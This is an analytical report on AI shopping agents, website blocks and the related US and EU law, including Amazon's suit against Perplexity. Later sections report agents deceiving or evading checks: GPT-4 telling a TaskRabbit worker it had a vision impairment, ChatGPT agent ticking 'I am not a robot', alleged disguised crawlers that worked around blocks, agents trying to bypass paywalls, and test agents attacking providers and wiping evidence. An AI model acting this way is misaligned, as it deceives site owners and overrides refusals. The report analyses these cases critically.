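Agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block. Manus, the one agent that Cloudflare fully blocked in the tests by Wang and colleagues, identifies itself. Amazon could name ChatGPT-User in a rule, but it alleged in its suit against Perplexity that it couldn't tell Comet from a human customer. Hiding works less well for cloud agents. Amazon recognised Muse even though Muse didn't identify itself, and DataDome could also pick out Muse's traffic. The incentive to hide is therefore strongest for agents that run on the user's own computer, which are also the hardest to give a signing key.

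### Making it pay to declare

A payment could change the result. Suppose the agent provider pays the site $2 per order and passes the cost on to the user. The site now earns $10 from a declared agent, more than the $9 it gets by blocking. The user gains $8, more than the $7 she gets by hiding the agent. Any fee between $1 and $3 would leave both better off than blocking or hiding would. Above $3, the user would gain more by hiding the agent.

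Yelp already charges for access. An agent trying to add someone to a restaurant's waiting list will probably fail unless its provider has a data licence. Neely calls Yelp's position "a price list, not a principle", which suggests that Yelp would admit agents for the right fee. Meta can afford to negotiate with Yelp, but someone who wrote her own agent to book a table twice a year can't. A flat licence fee has the same effect on her as a block, and in the example she would hide the fact that she was using an agent.

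A site could also reserve something useful for declared agents, such as live stock figures or a checkout without human checks. This would give agents a reason to identify themselves, but the site will still prefer to block them unless it gains too. Walmart may have found a way to gain. It chooses which products Muse sees, so it keeps some of the influence it has over customers on its own pages, and it could eventually charge sellers for a place on the list. Customers may then get an agent that works reliably but chooses from fewer products than they realise.

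Penalties can deter agents from hiding, but they don't give a site any reason to admit agents that declare themselves. If a detector catches three hidden agents in ten, a loss of about $24 for each one caught would be enough to make hiding worse than declaring. If the site keeps blocking declared agents, though, it still earns its $9 and the user gets nothing. The penalty may also fall on the wrong party, since the eBay users who reported suspended accounts may not have known whether their agents identified themselves. Losing an account with years of sales history would cost most sellers far more than $24.

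A table for a single order leaves out that sites and agent providers deal with each other repeatedly. In the example, a site that starts blocking earns an extra $1 per order until the provider responds by hiding its agent. The site then earns $1 less per order than it did before the block, for as long as the agent stays hidden. A patient site would therefore do better to admit declared agents, provided it believes that the provider could and would hide its agent if blocked. That threat is much more credible from the maker of a local agent like Comet than from Meta, because sites can already recognise Meta's cloud agent. Meta therefore has more to gain from partnerships.

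## Terms of use and computer-access law

When a shop says that agents aren't allowed, it may be referring to a contract term, a technical block or a law. A contract term in the shop's terms of use binds people who have agreed to it, such as a customer who opened an account. If she breaks it, the shop can close her account or sue her for any loss. A technical block is software that keeps the agent out. It works without anyone's agreement, but an agent that gets past it hasn't necessarily broken a law. A legal prohibition comes from a statute and applies even to people who never agreed to it. Breaking it can lead to fines or prison.

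One refusal can combine these. Amazon showed Muse's users a pop-up that blocked the agent. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its wording, which relied on the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed", and didn't mention a crime.

### Agent clauses at Amazon and eBay

Amazon prohibits "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). That clause fits a scraper copying prices better than an agent buying one pair of shoes. Amazon separately requires agents to "transparently identify themselves", a rule that covers the shopping agent too. Educated Guesswork quotes this rule from the complaint against Perplexity.

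eBay's user agreement is more explicit. Since 20 February 2026 it has prohibited "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots" without eBay's permission, along with any automated process that tries to place orders "without human review". A customer who approves every order satisfies that last condition, but her agent still buys for her, so her approval probably doesn't make it acceptable.

These terms bind the customer more clearly than the company that makes her agent. She agreed to them when she opened her account, while Perplexity or Meta may never have agreed to anything. It is less clear whether she is bound at a small shop where she has no account and her agent clicks "I agree" for her. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The agent's click may therefore bind her to terms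 that prohibit using an agent.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's computer, and the customer has to switch it on. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* describes how it works, drawing on Perplexity's appeal brief. When the customer asks for a product, the assistant captures what the browser is showing, as a screenshot or a copy of the page's code, and sends it encrypted to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the assistant carries out in the browser. Perplexity's servers exchange data only with the customer's computer, while the browser communicates with Amazon.

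SiliconANGLE reports that about a year before it sued, Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents, and that Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to evade it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. On 31 October it sent him a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), accusing Perplexity of covertly intruding into its store.

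Much of the dispute was about whether Comet's user-agent string should show when the assistant was active. Amazon wanted this disclosure, and SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that Amazon said it would let the company block the assistant. Perplexity refused, and its public reply, reposted by Sneos (2025), said that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" and that companies have no right to discriminate against users for their choice of AI.

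Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Amazon argued that a trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025).

### The injunction of March 2026

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what a company has to prove to win a claim like Amazon's. The defendant must have:

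1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorization, or beyond the authorization it had,
3. and so obtained information
4. from a protected computer, which includes practically any computer connected to the internet,
5. causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop Perplexity while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm money couldn't repair, and that fairness and the public interest favoured an order.

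On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted the injunction. She found that Comet had permission from customers to enter their accounts but not from Amazon, and that it probably needed both. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal.

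### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the appeal hearing that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Perplexity instead compared the situation to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and card details at a checkout, where Apple is not considered to have visited the shop.

On 4 August the three judges unanimously cancelled the injunction. Their argument about the CFAA, which WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out, runs roughly as follows:

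1. To "access" a computer is to enter it.
2. The customer's browser communicates with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers don't.
3. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions doesn't, by itself, amount to entering Amazon's servers.
4. Perplexity didn't enter through the assistant either. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the assistant is a tool.
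5. The customer is the one using that tool, so she accesses Amazon.
6. Amazon therefore probably can't show that Perplexity accessed its computers.

The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is a criminal law, even though companies can sue under it. If Perplexity's conduct were illegal, customers might be guilty of aiding it or of conspiracy. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise people who shop with an assistant.

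The argument depends most on steps 3 and 5. Amazon objected that Perplexity's servers aren't passive, since they direct the assistant inside password-protected accounts. The objection has some merit, because a person can enter one computer by controlling another. Suppose a criminal takes over a woman's laptop and makes its browser sign in to her bank. His own computer never contacts the bank, but it would be strange to say that she accessed the bank and he didn't. Comet differs mainly because the customer asked for help. The ruling is easier to defend if the customer's request matters as well as the route the data took, but the judges put more weight on the route.

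A similar objection applies to the judges' treatment of California's CDAFA. The law also covers a person who causes a computer "to be accessed", and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's instructions seem to cause input to Amazon's computers. The judges accepted that this definition is broader but held that the customer was still the person accessing Amazon or causing the access.

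Because Amazon's argument on access failed, the judges didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorization. So they didn't rule on whether Perplexity could lawfully leave out the label or release an update that got around Amazon's barrier.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the assistant made shopping worse and might not choose the best product or price, but the judges expected customers to blame the assistant for those problems. Amazon's evidence of a security risk was limited. The judges thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

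### Three earlier cases

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a site that brought people's social networks together. It used its members' Facebook accounts, with their permission, to promote itself. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network address, but Power switched to other addresses. The court held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the members, and that it had violated the CFAA by continuing after it received the letter. The court also said that breaching a site's terms doesn't by itself violate the CFAA.

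Comet's situation resembles Power's in most respects, since both had their users' permission and both continued after a warning. In 2026 the judges pointed out that the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had discussed only whether that access was authorized. According to Cooley, the facts also differ because Power's own systems sent messages on Facebook without going through a member's computer.

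*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate for money. His department's rules prohibited such searches, but he was authorized to use the database. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access under the CFAA, because an improper purpose doesn't make otherwise permitted access a violation. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or can't enter a system or a part of it.

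Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, applies the gate test from *Van Buren* to AI agents. Wu argues that the gate is open to a customer with a valid password, and that Amazon objects only to the software she uses. Wu compares this with *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, in which a support company used automated downloads that Oracle's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit found no violation of California's CDAFA because Rimini's customers had a right to the material. But in *Van Buren* the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or contracts and policies can too. A block aimed at one kind of software is a technical barrier, so *Van Buren* doesn't settle whether getting around it would violate the CFAA.

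In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ had copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of them to employers. The Ninth Circuit concluded in 2022 that collecting pages open to everyone probably isn't access "without authorization", because there is no access restriction to bypass. This conclusion helps an agent that compares prices on public pages but not one that signs in to an account.

The end of the *hiQ* case is also a warning to agent providers. The company had won the argument about hacking, but the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

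### What the ruling leaves open

The judges had limited evidence and were predicting who would win, so the trial court could still reach a different result after a full hearing. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Courts outside the western states don't have to follow the decision.

It also doesn't settle the law for agents in a provider's cloud. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could control its assistant "in such a way as to gain entry" to Amazon's servers. Muse's browser runs on Meta's computers, so steps 2 and 3 of the argument don't apply to it. Amazon asked Meta to keep the agent out of its store, and Meta declined, much as Power ignored Facebook's letter. If a court found that Meta itself had accessed Amazon's servers, it would have to decide whether the customer's permission was enough, and *Power Ventures* would then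 favour Amazon.

Where an agent runs is an odd basis for deciding whether its maker broke an anti-hacking law, because the customer using it may not know where that is. This test also gives companies a reason to build agents that are hard to identify. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that companies avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. That advice favours agents that run on the user's computer, which are hard to tell apart from ordinary customers and have no safe place to keep a shared signing key.

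Wu proposes that authorization depend instead on whose purposes the agent is serving. A provider would have its user's authorization wherever the agent ran, but would lose it by using her session for its own purposes. Meta would be authorized if Muse bought shoes for her, but not if Muse also copied Amazon's prices for a Meta product. This test would treat Comet and Muse alike. A shop can't see the customer's instructions, though, so it might have to sue to find out what the customer had asked for. Wu replies that the shop can examine the requests that reach its servers. That would help with the copied prices, but it would help less if a malicious page had tricked the agent into placing an order that neither the customer nor Meta wanted.

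Greater autonomy could also change the result. The judges described an assistant that relied on its user's direction. An always-on agent may detect a price cut and act days after its user's last instruction, which makes the agent harder to describe as simply the user's tool.

### Contract claims and the amended complaint

The judges wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access "via private terms of service for its users" (reproduced in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). These terms are contracts with customers, so to use them against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that the company had also agreed to them or had wrongly led customers to break them. Amazon's repeated warnings would at least help prove that Perplexity knew about the terms.

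Amazon could also act against the customers, for instance by closing their accounts, but Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that it had done so to anyone for using Comet. It has a commercial reason not to, since those people are trying to buy things from it. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users if Perplexity isn't responsible. He worries that stricter terms could expose people to liability they didn't know about, but he also sees why the law might support a site that has clearly refused agents.

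A trespass claim would be difficult in California, where a company generally has to show that the visitor damaged its computers or impaired how they worked, and one agent buying shoes does neither. The ruling didn't address trademark either, so a shop could still object if an agent's maker used the shop's name in a way that falsely suggested a partnership.

Amazon petitioned the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its case against Perplexity AI, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' unintended actions (summarised in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

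Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin reports that the complaint now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's servers did. That accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove that those servers contacted its store directly, because the ruling rests on the finding that they didn't.

Congress could also change the rules. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill that would create a federal framework for agents serving consumers. The bill's full title includes the words "Nondiscriminatory Transfer", which suggests that it would limit large sites' ability to refuse these agents.

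### The BOTS Act and ticket limits

Some laws prohibit circumventing a technical control, regardless of who accesses the computer. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (BOTS Act) makes it illegal to circumvent a security measure or other technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order in which people can buy. The act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It also prohibits anyone from selling tickets obtained through circumvention if they took part in it, or knew or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce the act.

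The Act doesn't prohibit bots as such. In its first cases under the Act, in January 2021, the FTC accused three New York ticket brokers of using software to buy tickets automatically, hiding their network addresses and opening hundreds of accounts in other people's names. The brokers agreed to judgments totalling more than $31 million, but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford more.

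In August 2025 the FTC sued another group of brokers, Key Investment Group. It alleged that they used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which had a limit of six tickets. That averages fewer than six tickets per account, so checking each account separately wouldn't have caught them.

A fan whose agent waits in the ordinary queue and buys two tickets doesn't seem to break this law, even if the agent never identifies itself. This is less certain if the agent gets past a CAPTCHA, because the ticket seller could argue that the test protects the queue and that the agent circumvented it. The fan could reply that she stayed within the ticket limit and took nobody's place, but the Act prohibits circumventing the control and has no general exception for people who buy only a few tickets.

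### Anti-circumvention claims over scraping

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) similarly prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumvention includes avoiding or bypassing such a measure without the copyright owner's permission. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act, even if the owner can't prove a loss, so a company that scrapes millions of pages could face very large damages.

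In October 2025 Reddit used this law to sue Perplexity and three web-data companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. It alleged that the data companies had bypassed Google's defences to take Reddit posts from Google's search results, and that Perplexity had used such data. As a trap, Reddit published a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and it alleged that Perplexity's answers included the post's contents within hours. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025, claiming that SerpApi had circumvented SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep bots away from its search results.

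Both suits raised the question of whether a system that separates people from bots "controls access" to a work that anyone with a browser can read. Reddit's position was further complicated because its users generally own the copyright in their posts and the bot defences belonged to Google. Google's complaint was more direct because it concerned its own system, but others own much of the material in its search results.

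An older case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007), suggests how the same law could reach shopping agents. A federal court in California found that Ticketmaster would probably win a DMCA claim against RMG, whose software helped brokers get past Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA. The court treated the CAPTCHA as a control on access to Ticketmaster's copyrighted pages. Goldman also cites the case in his comments on McCarthy's post. He understands that RMG gave its software to brokers, who then ran it themselves, which makes RMG's position rather like Perplexity's. RMG still lost on several legal theories.

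A shoe shop could make the same argument about its product photographs. But the customer is free to look at those photographs, and her agent isn't collecting them for resale. If courts applied the DMCA to her anyway, a shop could turn almost any bot check into a legal prohibition by putting a copyrighted picture behind it. That would undo much of the Ninth Circuit's caution in applying the CFAA.

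### Open banking in Europe

European law treats payment accounts differently. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in 2018, a customer has a right to let another company read her account information or start payments from her account. Her bank can't require the company to sign a contract with it first.

In return, the company must be authorised by or registered with a national regulator. It must identify itself to the bank whenever it connects, normally with a digital certificate that shows its regulatory status. A company that starts payments can't change the amount or the payee, and one that reads accounts can look only at those the customer has chosen. The customer usually proves her identity to the bank with two kinds of evidence, such as a password and her phone.

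The bank can still refuse, but only for "objectively justified" reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. A European bank therefore couldn't refuse a licensed service just because the service might move idle deposits elsewhere. The rules apply to payment accounts that customers can use online, so they don't cover shops and may not cover every savings account.

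This arrangement avoids the problem Perplexity faced at Amazon, where identifying its assistant would have gotten it blocked. In Europe, a payment company gets access because it identifies itself. The drawback is a licensing system that suits a large company much better than a person who wrote her own agent to check her balance. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on new payment rules that would also give customers a dashboard where they can see and withdraw the permissions they have given.

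### The same agent under each rule

Suppose a customer runs an agent on her laptop, and the agent looks like an ordinary browser and doesn't identify itself. The operators of the sites she visits have told the agent's maker to keep it out. The table compares this agent with an identical one that runs in the maker's cloud.

| Rule | What matters | On her laptop | In its maker's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
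| Site's terms | What she, or the maker, agreed to | She probably breaks a ban on agents | The same |
| CFAA, in the Ninth Circuit | Who accesses the site, and with whose permission | She does, so the maker probably isn't liable | Undecided; the maker is at greater risk |
| BOTS Act | Whether anyone circumvented a control on ticket limits or queues | No breach in an ordinary purchase; a bypassed CAPTCHA is a risk | The same |
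| DMCA | Whether anyone circumvented a control on access to copyrighted work | Possible if it bypasses a check | The same |
| EU payment rules | Whether the service is authorised and identifies itself | A service that uses her payment account needs both | The same |

The legal effect of the agent's failure to identify itself depends on the rule. It breaks Amazon's terms, and under the EU rules a payment service that failed to identify itself would lose its right of access. The Ninth Circuit did not rely on this failure in its finding about who accessed Amazon. Under the BOTS Act and the DMCA, the failure alone probably isn't circumvention, but altering the agent to get past a particular block might be.

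Even if her agent's maker won every case, the customer could still lose the Amazon account that holds her orders and returns. If the maker isn't the one accessing the store, she is, and Amazon can close her account.

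## How agents behave at a human check

News reports tend to say that an agent "bypassed" a human check both when the agent clicked a box and when its maker changed the software to get past a block. These acts differ in whether the site presented a question, whether the answer was true, and whether the site had already denied access.

### A scale of conduct

| Conduct | What happens | Muse at the shoe shop |
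|---|---|---|
| Declaring itself | The agent gives a true sign that it is an agent before anyone asks | Its requests carry Meta's signature |
| Non-disclosure | Nobody asks, and the agent gives no such sign, but sends only what its software ordinarily sends | Its browser looks like anyone else's |
| Handing over the check | The site asks for a person, and the agent waits for its user to respond | The customer ticks the box herself |
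| Answering falsely | The site asks for a person, and the agent responds as if it were one | Muse ticks "I am not a robot" |
| Disguising its signals | Someone alters what the agent sends so that the site takes it for a person or another program | Muse imitates a hand moving a mouse |
| Working around a refusal | The site has told the agent to stay out, and it gets in another way | The shop blocks Muse, which returns under another name |

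Answering falsely, using a disguise and working around a refusal are all forms of evasion. The model, its provider or its user may be responsible for any of them. For example, a model may tick a box on its own initiative, while a disguise is more likely to come from a provider that built it in or a user who switched it on.

Many checks, such as background scores, don't require the visitor to answer anything, so an agent that passes one in its ordinary settings has only failed to disclose that it is an agent. Most agents probably do no more than this, since Wang and colleagues found that current agents don't actively evade detection in their ordinary settings.

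On this scale, an agent that solves a picture grid itself has answered falsely, because the site uses the grid to check whether a person is there. This case is harder to place because the agent's answer about the pictures, such as which ones show buses, is true.

Handing the check to the user is honest, though the site may still be wrong about who is visiting. If the customer ticks the box and Muse then fills in the rest of the form, a person has passed the check but a program uses the result. This doesn't harm a shop that only wanted to slow down thieves, but a shop that bans agents would still object. The user also has to be available, which makes an agent that works overnight much less useful.

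Muse visited Amazon without identifying itself as an agent. After Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse out, the visits were also against Amazon's wishes, but the published accounts don't describe Muse finding a way past Amazon's block. Amazon does accuse Perplexity of working around a refusal, with an August 2025 update to its Comet browser.

### What providers tell their agents to do

The providers' published rules and positions cover different situations, and only some of them mention CAPTCHAs.

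| Provider | Stated rule or position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Operator asks its user to take over at logins and CAPTCHAs | January 2025 |
| OpenAI | At a CAPTCHA, sign-in or block, the cloud browser's task "may stop" | July 2026 |
| Google | Developers can have its browser-operating model refuse, or ask the user, before it bypasses a CAPTCHA | October 2025 |
| Anthropic | A safety check on each action of Claude in Chrome tests whether it is safe and matches the user's request | August 2026 |
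| Microsoft | A model fails its task if success would meaningfully violate the company's code of conduct | September 2026 (draft) |
| Meta | Muse's browsing is the user's own activity, so robots.txt doesn't apply | September 2026 |
| Perplexity | A user's assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" | November 2025 |

OpenAI's announcement of Operator gave the clearest rule, that the agent should hand the check to a person. Its page on the model behind Operator described a weaker rule, that the model asks for confirmation before it responds to a CAPTCHA. Google's announcement of its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model also let developers choose whether the model asks for confirmation or refuses. An agent that asks for confirmation still answers the check itself. If it ticks the box after the user confirms, it has answered falsely with the user's approval.

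OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for Operator's successor, has a rule for logins but none for CAPTCHAs. When a task needed a login, the agent paused and asked the user to take control of the browser, and it took no screenshots until the user handed control back. OpenAI has since replaced the agent with ChatGPT Work, which uses the cloud browser.

The cloud browser's rule again covers CAPTCHAs, but it is loosely worded. OpenAI says the task "may stop" at a CAPTCHA and ChatGPT "can return" the page to the user, so an agent that ticked the box and carried on wouldn't clearly break the rule. At launch, the browser stopped at every sign-in, but OpenAI's later Dots can sign in.

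The cloud browser also identifies itself by signing its requests under Web Bot Auth, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. A site that checks the signature therefore doesn't need a CAPTCHA to tell whether this visitor is a program.

Anthropic's rules for its browser agent mainly protect the user. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* says that Claude asks before purchases, financial actions and anything that can't be undone, and that users should keep it away from banking, health records and tasks involving credentials. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* adds that the agent works through the user's existing logins and that a classifier checks whether each action is safe and fits what the user asked for. Ticking a human-verification box while buying shoes might well pass that test, because the user asked for the shoes.

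Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more general. It tells Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and to report that it can't do a task rather than subvert a safeguard. It is unclear how the first rule applies to a tick box. The shop's owner sincerely wants to know who is visiting, but the question comes from software, and perhaps no one reads the answer.

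Meta's and Perplexity's positions in the table concern robots.txt and disclosure, and they don't settle what an agent should do when a page requires it to confirm that it is human.

### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on its Humanist AI Code of Conduct, draft rules for its MAI models. In *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, Hennis (2026) reports that the code takes priority, followed by the policies of the business that deploys the model and then the user's preferences. A model must fail a task that it could complete only by meaningfully violating the code.

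That protects the code's own rules, not a website's, though it sounds like a rule against working around a block. Many of the provisions Hennis describes concern people's control over the model. For instance, it must accept interruption and shutdown, and must not hide its actions from auditors. The code forbids a model to tick "I am not a robot" only if doing so violates one of its provisions, and a ban on hiding actions from auditors doesn't obviously cover hiding them from a shop.

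Another provision could even support the opposite conclusion. By default, web content has no authority over the model, a rule meant to stop malicious pages from giving it orders. But a notice barring agents is also web content, so a literal reading would let a model treat Amazon's pop-up as information it need not obey. A more sensible reading would distinguish text that tries to direct the agent's work from a site owner's decision about who may use the site. The model would still have to tell the two apart on the page, and a dishonest seller could plant a fake notice in a product review to keep agents away from a competitor. If an agent obeys a fake notice, the user's errand fails, which is usually much less harmful than obeying a fake order to buy something.

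Microsoft isn't yet using the draft to train its models. A revised version is due toward the end of the year and will guide development from 2027. The draft applies to models rather than products, so it doesn't cover another company's model that Microsoft hosts.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The best-known case of an AI system lying about a CAPTCHA occurred before GPT-4's release in March 2023. OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, test early versions of the model to see whether it could gain resources and act on its own. In one trial, the model needed a CAPTCHA solved and messaged a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit.

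The worker asked the model, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot." It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the test. The excuse was believable because CAPTCHAs shut out people who can't see them.

ARC's fuller account of the trial shows that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the model's actions on the web, because the model had no browser. The model did come up with the false excuse itself. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who examined the account, concluded that the model had far more human guidance than the news coverage implied.

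On the scale, this is an unusually clear false answer, because a person asked the question and believed the reply. Hiring the worker also differed from handing the check to a user, because a user who solves a CAPTCHA for her own agent knows what she is helping with, and the TaskRabbit worker didn't. The case shows that a language model could invent such a lie in 2023 if people set up the situation. It doesn't show how often this happens, and it didn't involve a finished product or an ordinary errand.

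### ChatGPT agent ticks the box

In July 2025, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a Reddit user posted screenshots of it at a Cloudflare check. The agent's running commentary, quoted by Tom's Hardware, included the line "I'll click the 'Verify you are human' checkbox to complete this verification." The agent ticked the box and continued.

There is little evidence for the episode. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that nobody had independently confirmed it and that no harm was known. Other users complain anonymously in *ChatGPT Agent not passing Cloudflare verification for chatgpt.com*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the agent couldn't get past the check, in one case when signing in to Shopify. Fayolle and colleagues later saw Turnstile stop the same agent at its verification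 page. The screenshots may still be genuine, since one site can be stricter than another.

If they are, the agent answered falsely, but that doesn't mean it intended to deceive anyone. Its narration reads as if it were filling in a form and the box were one more required field, and it told its user what it was doing. OpenAI also signed ChatGPT agent's requests, so Cloudflare may have received both the false tick and a signature that correctly identified the agent in the same visit.

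Under the rule for Operator six months earlier, a person would have ticked the box. The help page for ChatGPT agent had no rule on CAPTCHAs, so the episode doesn't contradict it.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler to access sites that had blocked it. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their pages after they disallowed its bots in robots.txt and blocked them by name. Cloudflare set up new domains that no search engine had listed and disallowed all bots in their robots.txt files. It then asked Perplexity's service about these domains and got detailed answers.

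Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared bots, it then saw visits from software that posed as an ordinary browser and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. It estimated this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, in addition to 20 to 25 million from the declared bots, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. If the account is right, Perplexity both disguised its bots and worked around a refusal.

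Perplexity denied Cloudflare's claims. A spokesman called Cloudflare's post a sales pitch and said that its screenshots showed no access to content. In a longer reply, the company argued that Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of Browserbase, which rents out remote browsers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase, or at most 1.5 percent of the traffic Cloudflare had counted.

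That would rebut the claim about volume, but it wouldn't explain the detailed answers about unlisted sites. Even 45,000 requests a day would matter if some went to sites that had just blocked Perplexity by name.

Perplexity also argued that fetching a page because a user has asked about it isn't crawling. Meta makes much the same argument for Muse, but the argument is weaker in Perplexity's case because the customers had specifically blocked Perplexity-User, the program that fetches pages for users.

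Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. Its page-fetching program read robots.txt and stopped. It also stopped when Cloudflare showed it a block page, and no undeclared program visited in its place. Another OpenAI product, however, apparently clicked through a human check that same summer. The result may no longer hold for robots.txt, since Fox found in 2026 that most programs that fetch pages for users ignore the file. Cloudflare also sells the controls that Perplexity was accused of defeating, though ChatGPT's good result makes it harder to argue that the test was designed to make every AI company fail.

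### Tests of whether agents hold back

hCaptcha tried browser agents on 20 common kinds of abuse, including opening multiple accounts and testing stolen cards. The agents attempted nearly every request. When they failed, it was generally because their tools weren't good enough, and rewording a request or using a basic trick overcame the few refusals. Some went further than the task required and tried to get around paywalls. A paywall is an explicit refusal to visitors who haven't paid, so those agents were trying to work around one.

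hCaptcha sells protection against exactly this, and its scenarios mostly test whether an agent will obey a dishonest user. That is a different question from whether an honest customer's agent will accept a shop's refusal. The attempts on paywalls are more relevant, because they suggest that an agent may treat a barrier as a technical problem to solve.

Roundtable's benchmark gives a more favourable picture. Many of its agents refused to attempt hCaptcha's puzzles, though others tried them. Both results can be true, because developers can train a model to stop at a CAPTCHA, which is easy to recognise, without making it stop at barriers in general.

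The most serious reported conduct occurred in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Fortune (2026) reported in August that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. The institute also found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Sol had taken "unsanctioned" actions. Some of the activity was directed at real people and organisations. A fake profile is a disguise, but an attack on a provider goes beyond anything on the scale. The tests show that capable agents can do far worse than tick a box falsely. They don't show how often Muse or ChatGPT would do such a thing at a checkout, because they didn't test shopping agents at a CAPTCHA.

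None of these tests directly measured how often an agent doing a legitimate task stops when a site plainly refuses it. FP-Agent came closer by accident, when three agents finished their tasks even though Cloudflare had blocked some requests from the companies behind them. The agents may have noticed the block and found another route, or they may not have needed the blocked requests.

A site's operator can't tell from its own records whether an agent declined a CAPTCHA or tried it and failed, because either way the agent leaves without buying anything. As agents get better at the puzzles, only those that decline them will still be turned away. To tell the two apart now, a tester would have to read the agent's record of its own steps or give it a check it can certainly pass.

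## Should an agent evade detection for its user?

Suppose Muse could certainly pass a shop's human check while the customer who wants the shoes is asleep. Whether it should is a moral question that courts have barely addressed and providers have only partly answered in their rules. People who disagree about it often have different conduct in mind. An agent that gives no sign of what it is does less to evade detection than one that ticks "I am not a robot", or one that comes back under another name after a shop has turned it away.

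### The human assistant

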